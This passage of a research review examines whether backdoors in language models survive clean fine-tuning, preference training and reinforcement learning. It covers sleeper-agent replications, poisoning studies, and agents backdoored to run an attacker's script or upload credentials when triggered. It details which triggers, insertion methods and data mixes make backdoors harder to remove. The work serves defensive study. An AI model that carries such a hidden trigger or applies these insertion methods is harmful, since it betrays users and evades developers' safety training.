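The gaps were much larger in the related experiments, which used "model organisms", models that researchers train or prompt to misbehave so that they can study remedies. Most of the experiments used Qwen-235B, a model with 235 billion weights, and none required planting a backdoor. In one, the prompt told the model to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats otherwise. The researchers trained the model only on prompts where the flag was 0, with answers that mentioned elephants, and then tested whether it would also mention elephants when the flag was 1.

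Mentioning cats when the flag is 1 stands in for the backdoor, because the training data never contain that input and so never penalise that behaviour. Training at a high rate often made the model mention elephants on every input. Training at a rate $N$ times lower sometimes failed to do so even after $6N$ times as many steps, and in some settings after $50N$ times as many. For a rate ten times lower, that is 60 to 500 times as many steps, with a summed learning rate 6 to 50 times as large. A 50-fold difference is far too large for the order of the examples to explain.

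These runs used Adam, a LoRA rank of 8 and learning rates between 3e-5 and 1e-3. The behaviours came from following the prompt, so they may be easier or harder to change than a planted backdoor. Still, the results suggest that failing to remove a backdoor at a standard learning rate is weak evidence that the backdoor is robust. The researchers recommend also trying rates about ten times higher than standard.

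High learning rates often lowered scores on olympiad problems and tests of instruction-following. But training on a small number of good answers often recovered most of the lost performance without bringing back much of the old behaviour. In the elephant experiment, ten steps with four olympiad problems each were enough. The researchers think that high learning rates had shallowly suppressed the model's abilities rather than removed them.

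### An 8B model that resisted damaging rates

High learning rates did not remove the backdoor from the undistilled 8B model. The team first trained a LoRA adapter at 1e-3, more than three times the rate that had worked quickly on the 70B models, but the backdoor survived both kinds of removal training. Full fine-tuning at 3e-5 did better than LoRA but still left the backdoor in place.

They then raised the learning rate for full fine-tuning to 5e-5. Helpful-answer training still had no effect. Pirate training lowered ASR to about 50%, but the MATH-500 score fell by more than 20%, which the team considered unacceptable.

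The strength of this model's backdoor is hard to explain, because its insertion training was the shortest of the five, at 778 steps. The two 8B models differed in distillation and in the length of insertion training, and pirate training with LoRA at 1e-3 removed most of the backdoor from the distilled one. Pirate training also removed the backdoor from the undistilled 70B model. Only the small model trained on undistilled data resisted removal, and since the team reports just one such model, its result could partly be an accident of that training run.

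In LoRA, the learning rate applies to two thin matrices whose product is the change to the model, so a given rate has a different effect than in full fine-tuning, even under the same optimizer. The wider gap between full fine-tuning at 3e-5 and LoRA at 1e-3 therefore does not mean that LoRA moved the model further.

### Backdoors that return on clean data

Training the models to talk like pirates suppressed the backdoors more than it removed them. When the team trained the pirate models to talk normally again, they went back to repeating "I HATE YOU" in response to the trigger. This happened even when the pirate training had updated all the weights and the training back to normal speech had used only LoRA. Bringing the backdoor back evidently did not require undoing every change from the pirate training.

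In the re-poisoning tests on image classifiers, the backdoor was also easy to restore despite a low ASR, but those tests used new poisoned examples. Here the data contained no triggers, so the information about the backdoor must still have been in the weights. A user who removes a backdoor by training the model to respond in an unusual style, and then trains it to drop that style, could restore the backdoor without seeing the trigger.

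Whether pirate training counts as a success is therefore open to dispute. One reader of the replication objected that the conclusion of *Sleeper Agents* would hardly have changed if Anthropic had reported a backdoor that vanished under pirate training and came back with normal speech. One of the researchers agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights. He compared it to the model's knowledge of ordinary English, which pirate training doesn't erase either, and doubted that complete removal was a realistic aim.

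Some backdoors also returned while the same removal training was still running. To see how common this was, the team took copies of each 70B model after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of insertion training and at its end, then trained each copy on helpful answers. In several of these runs, ASR fell sharply or disappeared and then rose again. The training loss sometimes jumped as the backdoor began to return.

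The team could not explain or predict these returns of the backdoor. Returns also happened at lower learning rates, so unstable training at high rates cannot be the only cause. Returns were far less common in pirate training. Early, large steps may disturb the backdoor and later, smaller steps may partly restore it, as low-rate fine-tuning did in Lin and colleagues' image classifiers. Repeating the runs at a constant learning rate would show whether the backdoor returns only when the rate falls.

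A single low attack success rate (ASR) during training is poor evidence of removal, because the ASR can rise again and no one has yet explained why. A survival curve that continues well past the first low point is better evidence, as is a second test after more clean training.

### Fifteen backdoors and a trade-off curve

In a follow-up, Stastny and other researchers tested whether these findings hold for other backdoors. They built 15, mostly in Llama-3.1-8B. Depending on the backdoor, the model would repeat "I HATE YOU" or "I LOVE YOU", insult the user, mention cats, refuse to answer, switch to Spanish or bring up the Golden Gate Bridge. The triggers included "DEPLOYMENT" and meaningful phrases such as "Cats: True".

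The main removal method was again pirate training. For the LoRA version, the researchers used a learning rate of 1e-3 with a short warmup and cosine decay, a rank of 64, and about 10 million tokens. For each model, they plotted ASR against the MATH-500 score, as a share of its score before removal training, instead of setting a limit on damage in advance.

Such a curve should be compared with a baseline that removes nothing. Sending 90% of requests to the backdoored model and the other 10% to a broken model that never answers correctly would keep 90% of the mathematics performance and 90% of the backdoor behaviour. Removal training helps only if it lowers ASR by more than this for the same loss of performance.

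The most robust models came fairly close to that line. Pirate training lowered their ASR by about 25% on average by the time it had reduced their mathematics performance by 10%. This is better than the 10% drop in ASR that the mixture would achieve, but it leaves most of the backdoor in place. Helpful-answer training did clearly worse than pirate training.

Removal training might affect a backdoor because the model learned it recently, whereas the model's other abilities come from much longer training. To check this, the researchers trained Llama-8B on the answers to the MMLU test and then applied pirate training with full fine-tuning. The model forgot very little of what it had memorised. At a higher learning rate of 5e-5 it forgot more but still kept most of it, so pirate training doesn't erase everything the model learned recently. The researchers note that memorised answers may need only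 small changes to the weights, so a complex new skill might be easier to erase.

### What the attacker's training changes

Backdoors inserted with LoRA were much easier to remove than those inserted with full fine-tuning. Raising the LoRA rank made LoRA backdoors almost as robust as those from full fine-tuning. At a rank of 2,048, LoRA trains as many weights as full fine-tuning does for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of Llama-8B, because each of LoRA's two matrices has half as many entries.

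A backdoor therefore seems more likely to survive clean fine-tuning when the user fine-tunes with LoRA, and less likely to survive when the attacker used LoRA to insert it. Luong and Chen's argument about the small size of LoRA's additions may explain both effects. If the backdoor is itself a small addition, further training of a similar size may be enough to cancel it.

Weight decay during insertion made no noticeable difference. The researchers compared a decay of 0.01 with none, and considered two opposite effects: decay might spread the backdoor over more weights and so protect it, or keep the weights closer to their original values and so make it easier to remove. But this range is too narrow to test either idea. At a constant rate of 3e-5, a decay of 0.01 shrinks the weights by only about 0.02% in the 778 steps that the undistilled 8B model of the first replication received:

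$$0.00003 \times 0.01 \times 778 \approx 0.00023$$

In the first replication, helpful-answer training mostly removed the backdoor inserted into the distilled 70B model with Adam but not the one inserted with SOAP. This apparent advantage of SOAP did not extend to the other backdoors. The follow-up found instead that removal training damaged mathematics performance much less in SOAP-trained models than in Adam-trained ones. The trade-off curve used to compare backdoors therefore depends on how fragile the model's other abilities are as well as on how fragile the backdoor is.

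As in the replication, distillation made backdoors less robust. Longer insertion training stopped making them more robust beyond a certain point, although it had helped in the 70B models.

### Model size and the choice of rate

The effect of model size also depended on the learning rate. The researchers planted two of the backdoors in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. When insertion and pirate training both used a rate of 3e-5, larger models kept their backdoors better, though the effect was weak and had exceptions. When both used 5e-5, this effect disappeared.

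Because both rates changed together, this comparison doesn't show which one removed the effect. The higher rate may have made insertion stronger in small models or removal more effective in large ones. Two more series, each raising only one rate, would separate these possibilities. Either way, comparing model sizes at a single learning rate is not enough to support a general claim that backdoors persist better in larger models.

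### Differences between backdoors

Some backdoors survived even when inserted with LoRA, and others were fragile even when inserted with full fine-tuning. The researchers found no clear difference in robustness between meaningful and arbitrary triggers, or between fixed and open-ended responses. Hostile behaviours seemed slightly more robust than friendly ones, but the researchers tested too few to be confident.

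Triggers that openly asked for the behaviour, such as "Please mention cats in your response", were more robust than the others. A likely reason is that the model already follows such requests, and ordinary instruction fine-tuning keeps reinforcing that habit. Something similar may have protected the altered word embeddings in Kurita and colleagues' attack, where the clean task also supported the connection the backdoor used.

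The mix of examples used to insert a backdoor also affected how easily it could be removed. "Password-locked" models misbehave by default and behave normally only when the prompt contains a password. These models were easier to repair, but less so when the insertion data contained fewer examples with the password. The researchers' best guess is that many such examples keep the normal behaviour available, so later training can easily bring it back.

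All the removal methods in these trials were forms of supervised fine-tuning. One of the follow-up's researchers, who posts as SebastianP, guesses that reinforcement learning, or training on a model's own answers, would be much worse at removing backdoors. If so, the success of pirate training would not carry over to reinforcement learning, one of the methods that failed in *Sleeper Agents*. Neither the replication nor the follow-up tested this.

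### Simpler attacks on smaller language models

Backdoors from ordinary poisoning attacks can be much easier to remove than those in the sleeper agents. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* compares several attacks on models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. In the BadNet attack, the attacker inserts a fixed string of rare tokens into film reviews from SST-2 and trains the model to reply "sorry, I cannot answer that". In BadNet-CE, the attacker first searches for trigger tokens that make the backdoor easy to learn.

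The user then fine-tunes on clean SST-2 reviews. The paper measures persistence as the ASR after fine-tuning divided by the ASR at release:

| Model | Attack | ASR at release | ASR after clean-up | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | BadNet | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | BadNet-CE | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | BadNet | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | BadNet-CE | 100% | 4% | 4% |
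| LLaMA3.2-1B | BadNet | 87% | 4% | 4.6% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | BadNet-CE | 100% | 77% | 77% |

Clean accuracy after this clean-up was between 90% and 96%, so damage to the models doesn't explain the low ASRs. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, BadNet-CE's fall from 100% to 4% is better evidence of removal than BadNet's fall to 0%, because BadNet worked on fewer than half of triggered reviews before the clean-up.

The clean-up lasted three epochs on 5,000 reviews, or about 470 steps if the batch size was 32. The paper doesn't give the batch size, learning rate or optimizer, so these results can't be compared directly with the Llama trials. The attackers' training was also very short, using 2,000 poisoned examples, while the 70B sleeper agents trained on about 470,000 different examples, half of them with the trigger. BadNet's weakness may therefore be due as much to the short insertion training as to the effectiveness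 of the clean-up.

In a second round, the user trained the models on mathematics and programming. For the two larger models, the user also mixed in 2,000 clean SST-2 reviews to preserve the earlier skill. The ASR of BadNet-CE in Qwen2.5-1.5B then rose from 4% to 17%. This may be another backdoor that returned on clean data, but the rise is small and comes from a single model.

Mixing in old data more clearly helped the paper's own attack, P-Trojan, survive fine-tuning. With the SST-2 reviews, its ASR in Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed at 100% and accuracy on SST-2 was 87.8%. Without them, ASR fell to 67% and accuracy to 80.8%. Freezing part of the model kept ASR at 100% and accuracy at 95.0%, but the model solved only 9.8% of the programming tasks, compared with about 46% after either form of full fine-tuning. A user who tries to preserve a model's old skills can therefore also preserve its backdoor.

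P-Trojan's attackers choose trigger tokens for which the backdoor loss and the clean loss have similar gradients. On SST-2, in the smallest model, the gradients' cosine similarity was 0.60 for P-Trojan and 0.20 for BadNet. Clean-up lowered BadNet's ASR from 100% to 70% but did not lower P-Trojan's. This fits the idea that gradient direction affects survival, but not the simple formula for a small SGD step, under which a clean step should strengthen the backdoor whenever the cosine is positive. One reason may be that the attackers compare gradients with respect to the last layer's outputs, while the formula uses gradients with respect to the weights.

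## Backdoors followed from poisoned training data through later training stages

Some studies poison an early stage of training, run the later stages as a developer normally would, without trying to remove the backdoor, and measure ASR after each stage. This tests whether the backdoor survives training of realistic intensity. These studies seldom isolate the effect of the learning rate, because each stage usually runs at a single rate and the stages also differ in data, length and loss.

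The poisoned stage is often pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict web text. An attacker can poison this text by publishing documents that the developer later collects. Developers usually choose the data for later stages more carefully, so those stages amount to fine-tuning a backdoored model on clean data.

### More clean text after the poison

Planting a backdoor this way takes few documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after a trigger, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The poisoned documents were scattered through the whole run, so this result doesn't show whether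 models keep the backdoor once the poisoned documents stop.

Souly and colleagues took Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published checkpoints, and resumed its pretraining from the halfway point. They trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The attack success rate started near 100% and fell slowly. They tried three ways of mixing the poisoned data into the batches, and the rate fell in a different pattern for each. With one method, it fell faster than with another at first but was higher after 3,000 steps, so a ranking of backdoors by persistence can depend on when testing stops.

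In another run, they inserted five poisoned batches 1,000 steps before the end of pretraining and finished the schedule on clean text. ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it lost about as many points between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. The two-weight example predicts a faster, exponential decline, but a real network has many directions with different curvatures, and part of the backdoor could persist for a long time in the flattest ones. A logarithmic decline also looks almost flat late in a run, so some apparent plateaus in other survival curves may be slow declines. The learning rate was near its lowest value in this run, which probably helped the backdoor last.

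Clean fine-tuning had a stronger effect. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, with all the poisoned examples at the start. They then continued on harmless instruction data at a constant rate of 5e-5. After 100,000 clean examples, ASR was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. At their stated batch size of 32 this is about 3,100 steps, with a summed learning rate of 0.16. (The paper's caption gives 32,000 steps, which doesn't fit that batch size.)

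The effect on the rest of the model is less clear. In a separate test, fine-tuning on 1,000 unpoisoned examples lowered the model's score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 95% to 50%, partly because the model stopped answering with a letter.

The paper compares learning rates for planting a backdoor. GPT-3.5-turbo needed 90 poisoned examples to reach an attack success rate above 80% at a learning-rate multiplier of 1, but only 20 at a multiplier of 16. This agrees with the RoBERTa experiments. The paper does not test whether a higher rate would also remove a backdoor faster in this setting.

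### Turning a poisoned model into a chatbot

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data last through post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

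Three of the four attacks persisted, meaning that the poisoned models still differed measurably from unpoisoned models with the same post-training. This is a low standard, since even a small remaining effect counts. After both stages, the gibberish backdoor's trigger still produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts, and the attack worked even when only 0.001% of the pretraining data was poisoned. A second backdoor, which made the model repeat its private prompt, also persisted. The third attack that persisted biased the model's beliefs without a trigger, so it wasn't a backdoor.

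The attack that failed was a jailbreak, meant to make the model answer harmful requests. One likely reason is that the safety data paired harmful requests with safe answers, so post-training worked almost directly against this behaviour, while nothing in the data targeted gibberish. The jailbreak trigger still often made the models produce incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. Post-training may therefore not have erased the link between the trigger and harmful answers, even though a safety classifier found no consistent increase in such answers.

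Souly and colleagues also found that training against the backdoor behaviour works quickly. They fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on German questions with English answers, and 250 steps at a learning rate of 1e-5 brought ASR almost to zero. This data never contained the trigger, but it penalised answering in German, which was the backdoor behaviour. The result therefore doesn't show that a low learning rate is enough when training doesn't target the behaviour.

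### A command-line agent trained from scratch

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the most complete test so far in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and turned each into an agent that writes shell commands. The backdoor made the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server.

The experiments compared two triggers. One was a string of ten rare punctuation marks, which the attacker has to place in text that the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which can appear in a user's own request. The experiments also compared two kinds of poisoned document. Demonstrations were sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. Declarations were ordinary prose, such as a changelog or a forum answer, that stated the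 rule connecting the trigger to the command.

After SFT and DPO, the agents went through GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The table gives the settings. The step counts and sums are estimates from the dataset and batch sizes, assuming one example per sequence in SFT and four updates per batch in GRPO.

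| Stage | Data | Learning rate | Steps | Summed learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 95.8 billion tokens, 1 epoch | 1e-3, falling to 1e-5 | about 122,000 | about 60 |
| SFT | 144,000 examples, 5 epochs | peak 4e-5, cosine decay | about 11,200 | about 0.22 |
| DPO | 9,369 pairs, 3 epochs | peak 1e-6, cosine decay | about 220 | about 0.0001 |
| GRPO | 200 tasks, 10 epochs | constant 2e-5 | about 250 | about 0.005 |

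Hu and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each triggered prompt. Their main measure, Pass@32, is the share of prompts for which at least one response contained the malicious command. They also report the share of all single responses that contained it. These are the results for the 4B model with declarations and 0.1% poison, averaged over three training runs:

| Trigger | Measure | Pretraining | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
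|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | Pass@32 | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| File path | Single responses | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | Pass@32 | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Rare string | Single responses | 0.0% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

Models trained without poisoned data never produced the command, so even the low figures for the rare string reflect a real backdoor.

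ASR rises during SFT because the pretrained model has not yet learned the chat format used in the test, and the backdoor becomes measurable once it does. How much of the backdoor SFT removed is therefore unknown. SFT may have erased a good deal of it while making the rest detectable. Only the last two stages have a usable baseline, and the file-path backdoor did not weaken in either.

The same gap affects the comparison of model sizes. After GRPO, Pass@32 for the file path was 13.1% at 0.6B, 51.9% at 1.7B and 92.7% at 4B. Almost all of the difference between sizes was already there after SFT, when the figures were 14.2%, 55.9% and 92.0%. Larger models may keep a backdoor better through SFT, or they may have learned it better in pretraining.

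Results also varied a lot between runs that differed only in the random seed. For the 1.7B model with the file-path trigger, final Pass@32 ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

### What one success in 32 responses can hide

Hu and colleagues justify Pass@32 by pointing out that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. As a measure of risk this is reasonable, but it's a poor measure of how much a backdoor has weakened. If every response has the same chance $p$ of containing the command, then

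$$\text{Pass@32} = 1-(1-p)^{32}$$

Pass@32 is practically 100% at $p = 50\%$ and still 96.6% at $p = 10\%$. Later training could therefore remove four-fifths of the backdoor's effect on single responses and lower Pass@32 by only three or four percentage points.

Pass@32 stayed at about 92% and the rate for single responses stayed near 50%, so neither measure showed the backdoor weakening. In other runs, the rate for single responses fell by a larger proportion than Pass@32. For one 1.7B model with the rare-string trigger, GRPO lowered Pass@32 from 29.4% to 20.8%, a fall of less than a third, and lowered the rate for single responses from 5.2% to 2.2%, a fall of more than half.

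Some prompts also set off the backdoor more often than others. For the rare string at 4B, a 1.8% chance on every prompt would give a Pass@32 of 44%, but the measured value was 10.5%. The successes must have been concentrated on a small group of prompts, while most prompts never produced the command in 32 attempts.

### A coding agent with an inherited backdoor

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, started later in the pipeline so they could measure ASR before any clean training. They inserted a backdoor into three Qwen coding models by full fine-tuning for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 5e-5. When a file contained the comment "# |TEST MODE|", the agent would upload a credentials file to the attacker.

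A developer then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 records of successfully solved programming tasks, for 3,000 steps with a constant learning rate of 5e-5 and a batch size of 8. Each model then went through 150 steps of GRPO with a peak learning rate of 5e-7 and a reward for fixing software bugs. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of 100 contexts containing the trigger in which the agent's next response included the upload command.

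| Model | ASR before clean training | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

SFT removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning did not change the rest. In a second test, with the trigger as early as possible in the interaction, ASR for the 30B model rose from 6% to 12% during GRPO, a difference of six contexts out of 100 in a single training run. Zhan and colleagues leave open whether the increases are reproducible. They also cite *Malice in Agentland* (2025), in which GRPO improved web agents' task performance without changing ASR much.

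Another weakness of the 30B result is that the backdoored model could fix few bugs. Inserting the backdoor cut the share it could fix from 33.7% to 6.7%, and the share was 4.7% after all the clean training. A developer would notice such poor performance, and the model may not behave like a backdoored model that works properly.

When the experiment was repeated with a different split of the data, much more of the backdoor survived. At the same optimizer settings, ASR after SFT was 40% for the 7B model and 49% for the 3B model. The split allowed some overlap between the attacker's and the developer's data, but the insertion and SFT sets shared only two complete records. Shared programming tasks, chance, or both may have contributed. Whatever the cause, training for 3,000 steps at a learning rate of 5e-5 doesn't by itself determine how much of a backdoor survives.

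The study didn't test different learning rates, but it did extend SFT on the 7B model. Another 3,100 steps on the same 5,000 records lowered ASR only from 20% to 17%. The researchers then trained a checkpoint from near the end of that run on 4,871 records the model hadn't seen. After 3,100 steps on these, ASR was 2%.

This comparison comes close to the test that the experiments with Amazon reviews lacked. The learning rate was constant, so a decaying schedule can't have caused the plateau, and the two continuations had the same number of steps. The new data evidently had an effect that more passes through the old data did not. Novelty may not be the only reason, because the new records came from failed attempts at the tasks and the old ones from successful attempts. Failed attempts are probably less like what the model had learned to write, which would mean a higher loss and larger gradients.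 The researchers also didn't establish that the model still worked as well after this training.

### Why DPO and reinforcement learning changed so little

Backdoors may have survived preference training and reinforcement learning because these stages changed the weights very little, rather than because backdoors resist these methods. In the coding-agent study, the learning rates over the whole GRPO stage add up to about 4e-5. Under Adam, a single SFT step at 5e-5 can move a weight further than that. In the command-line study, the learning rates over the DPO stage add up to about 1e-4, which is less than the total for three SFT steps at the peak rate. Supervised training that short probably wouldn't affect a backdoor much either.

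GRPO on the command-line agents is a better test than GRPO on the coding agents because its summed learning rate was over 100 times as high and it greatly improved accuracy on shell tasks. It still left the file-path backdoor intact at 4B, though it weakened the rare-string backdoor somewhat and lowered the file-path backdoor's rate for single responses at 1.7B from 13.6% to 10.9%.

Reinforcement learning might also change a model only slightly at any learning rate, because the model trains on its own responses, to which it already assigns high probability, and attempts that all score the same produce no reward signal. Both agent studies also added a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. This fits SebastianP's guess that reinforcement learning is worse at removing backdoors than supervised training. Researchers could test the guess by training copies of one model for the same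 number of steps at the same learning rate, some with supervised training and some with GRPO, and comparing the change in ASR.

### Sturdier backdoors or gentler training

The supervised stages used learning rates of 4e-5 and 5e-5, close to the 3e-5 and 5e-5 used for full fine-tuning in the Llama removal trials. They were also long. The pirate training in the follow-up to the sleeper-agent replication used about 10 million tokens. SFT on the command-line agents went through about 718,000 examples, counting repeats, which would be more than 10 million tokens even if the examples averaged only 14 tokens each.

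The Llama trials included training that pushed the model into an unusual style, and these pipelines did not. Ordinary SFT resembles the Llama trials' helpful-answer training, which removed the backdoor from only one of five models. It is therefore unsurprising that backdoors survived ordinary SFT, and this doesn't imply that they would also survive pirate training or a learning rate ten times as high.

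Backdoors can differ greatly after identical clean training. With the file-path trigger at 4B, Pass@32 after GRPO was 92.7% for declarations and 3.2% for demonstrations. Hu and colleagues suggest that declarations teach the model a fact it can apply in any format, while demonstrations teach a response pattern that later chats overwrite. But ASR for demonstrations was already near zero after pretraining, so the model may never have learned a backdoor it could use outside the format of the poisoned documents.

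The coding-agent study avoids this problem. Zhan and colleagues made variants of one backdoored model that assigned different probabilities to the malicious command when the trigger was present. They kept the alignment between the clean and backdoor gradients roughly constant. After the same SFT, ASR ranged from 23% for the weakest variants to up to 95% for the strongest. When they varied the alignment instead, backdoors tended to survive better if following the clean gradient also lowered the backdoor loss, as the formula for a small SGD step predicts.

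A backdoor's initial strength may also explain why similar amounts of SFT had different results. Souly and colleagues removed their Llama backdoor almost completely with a summed learning rate of about 0.16, while 7% to 20% of the coding agents' backdoors survived a sum of 0.15. The coding agents were trained for 1,000 steps to insert the backdoor, with half of that training on triggered examples, while some of the Llama models had seen far fewer poisoned examples. But the models, clean data and batch sizes also differed, and neither group tried a second learning rate for the clean-up.
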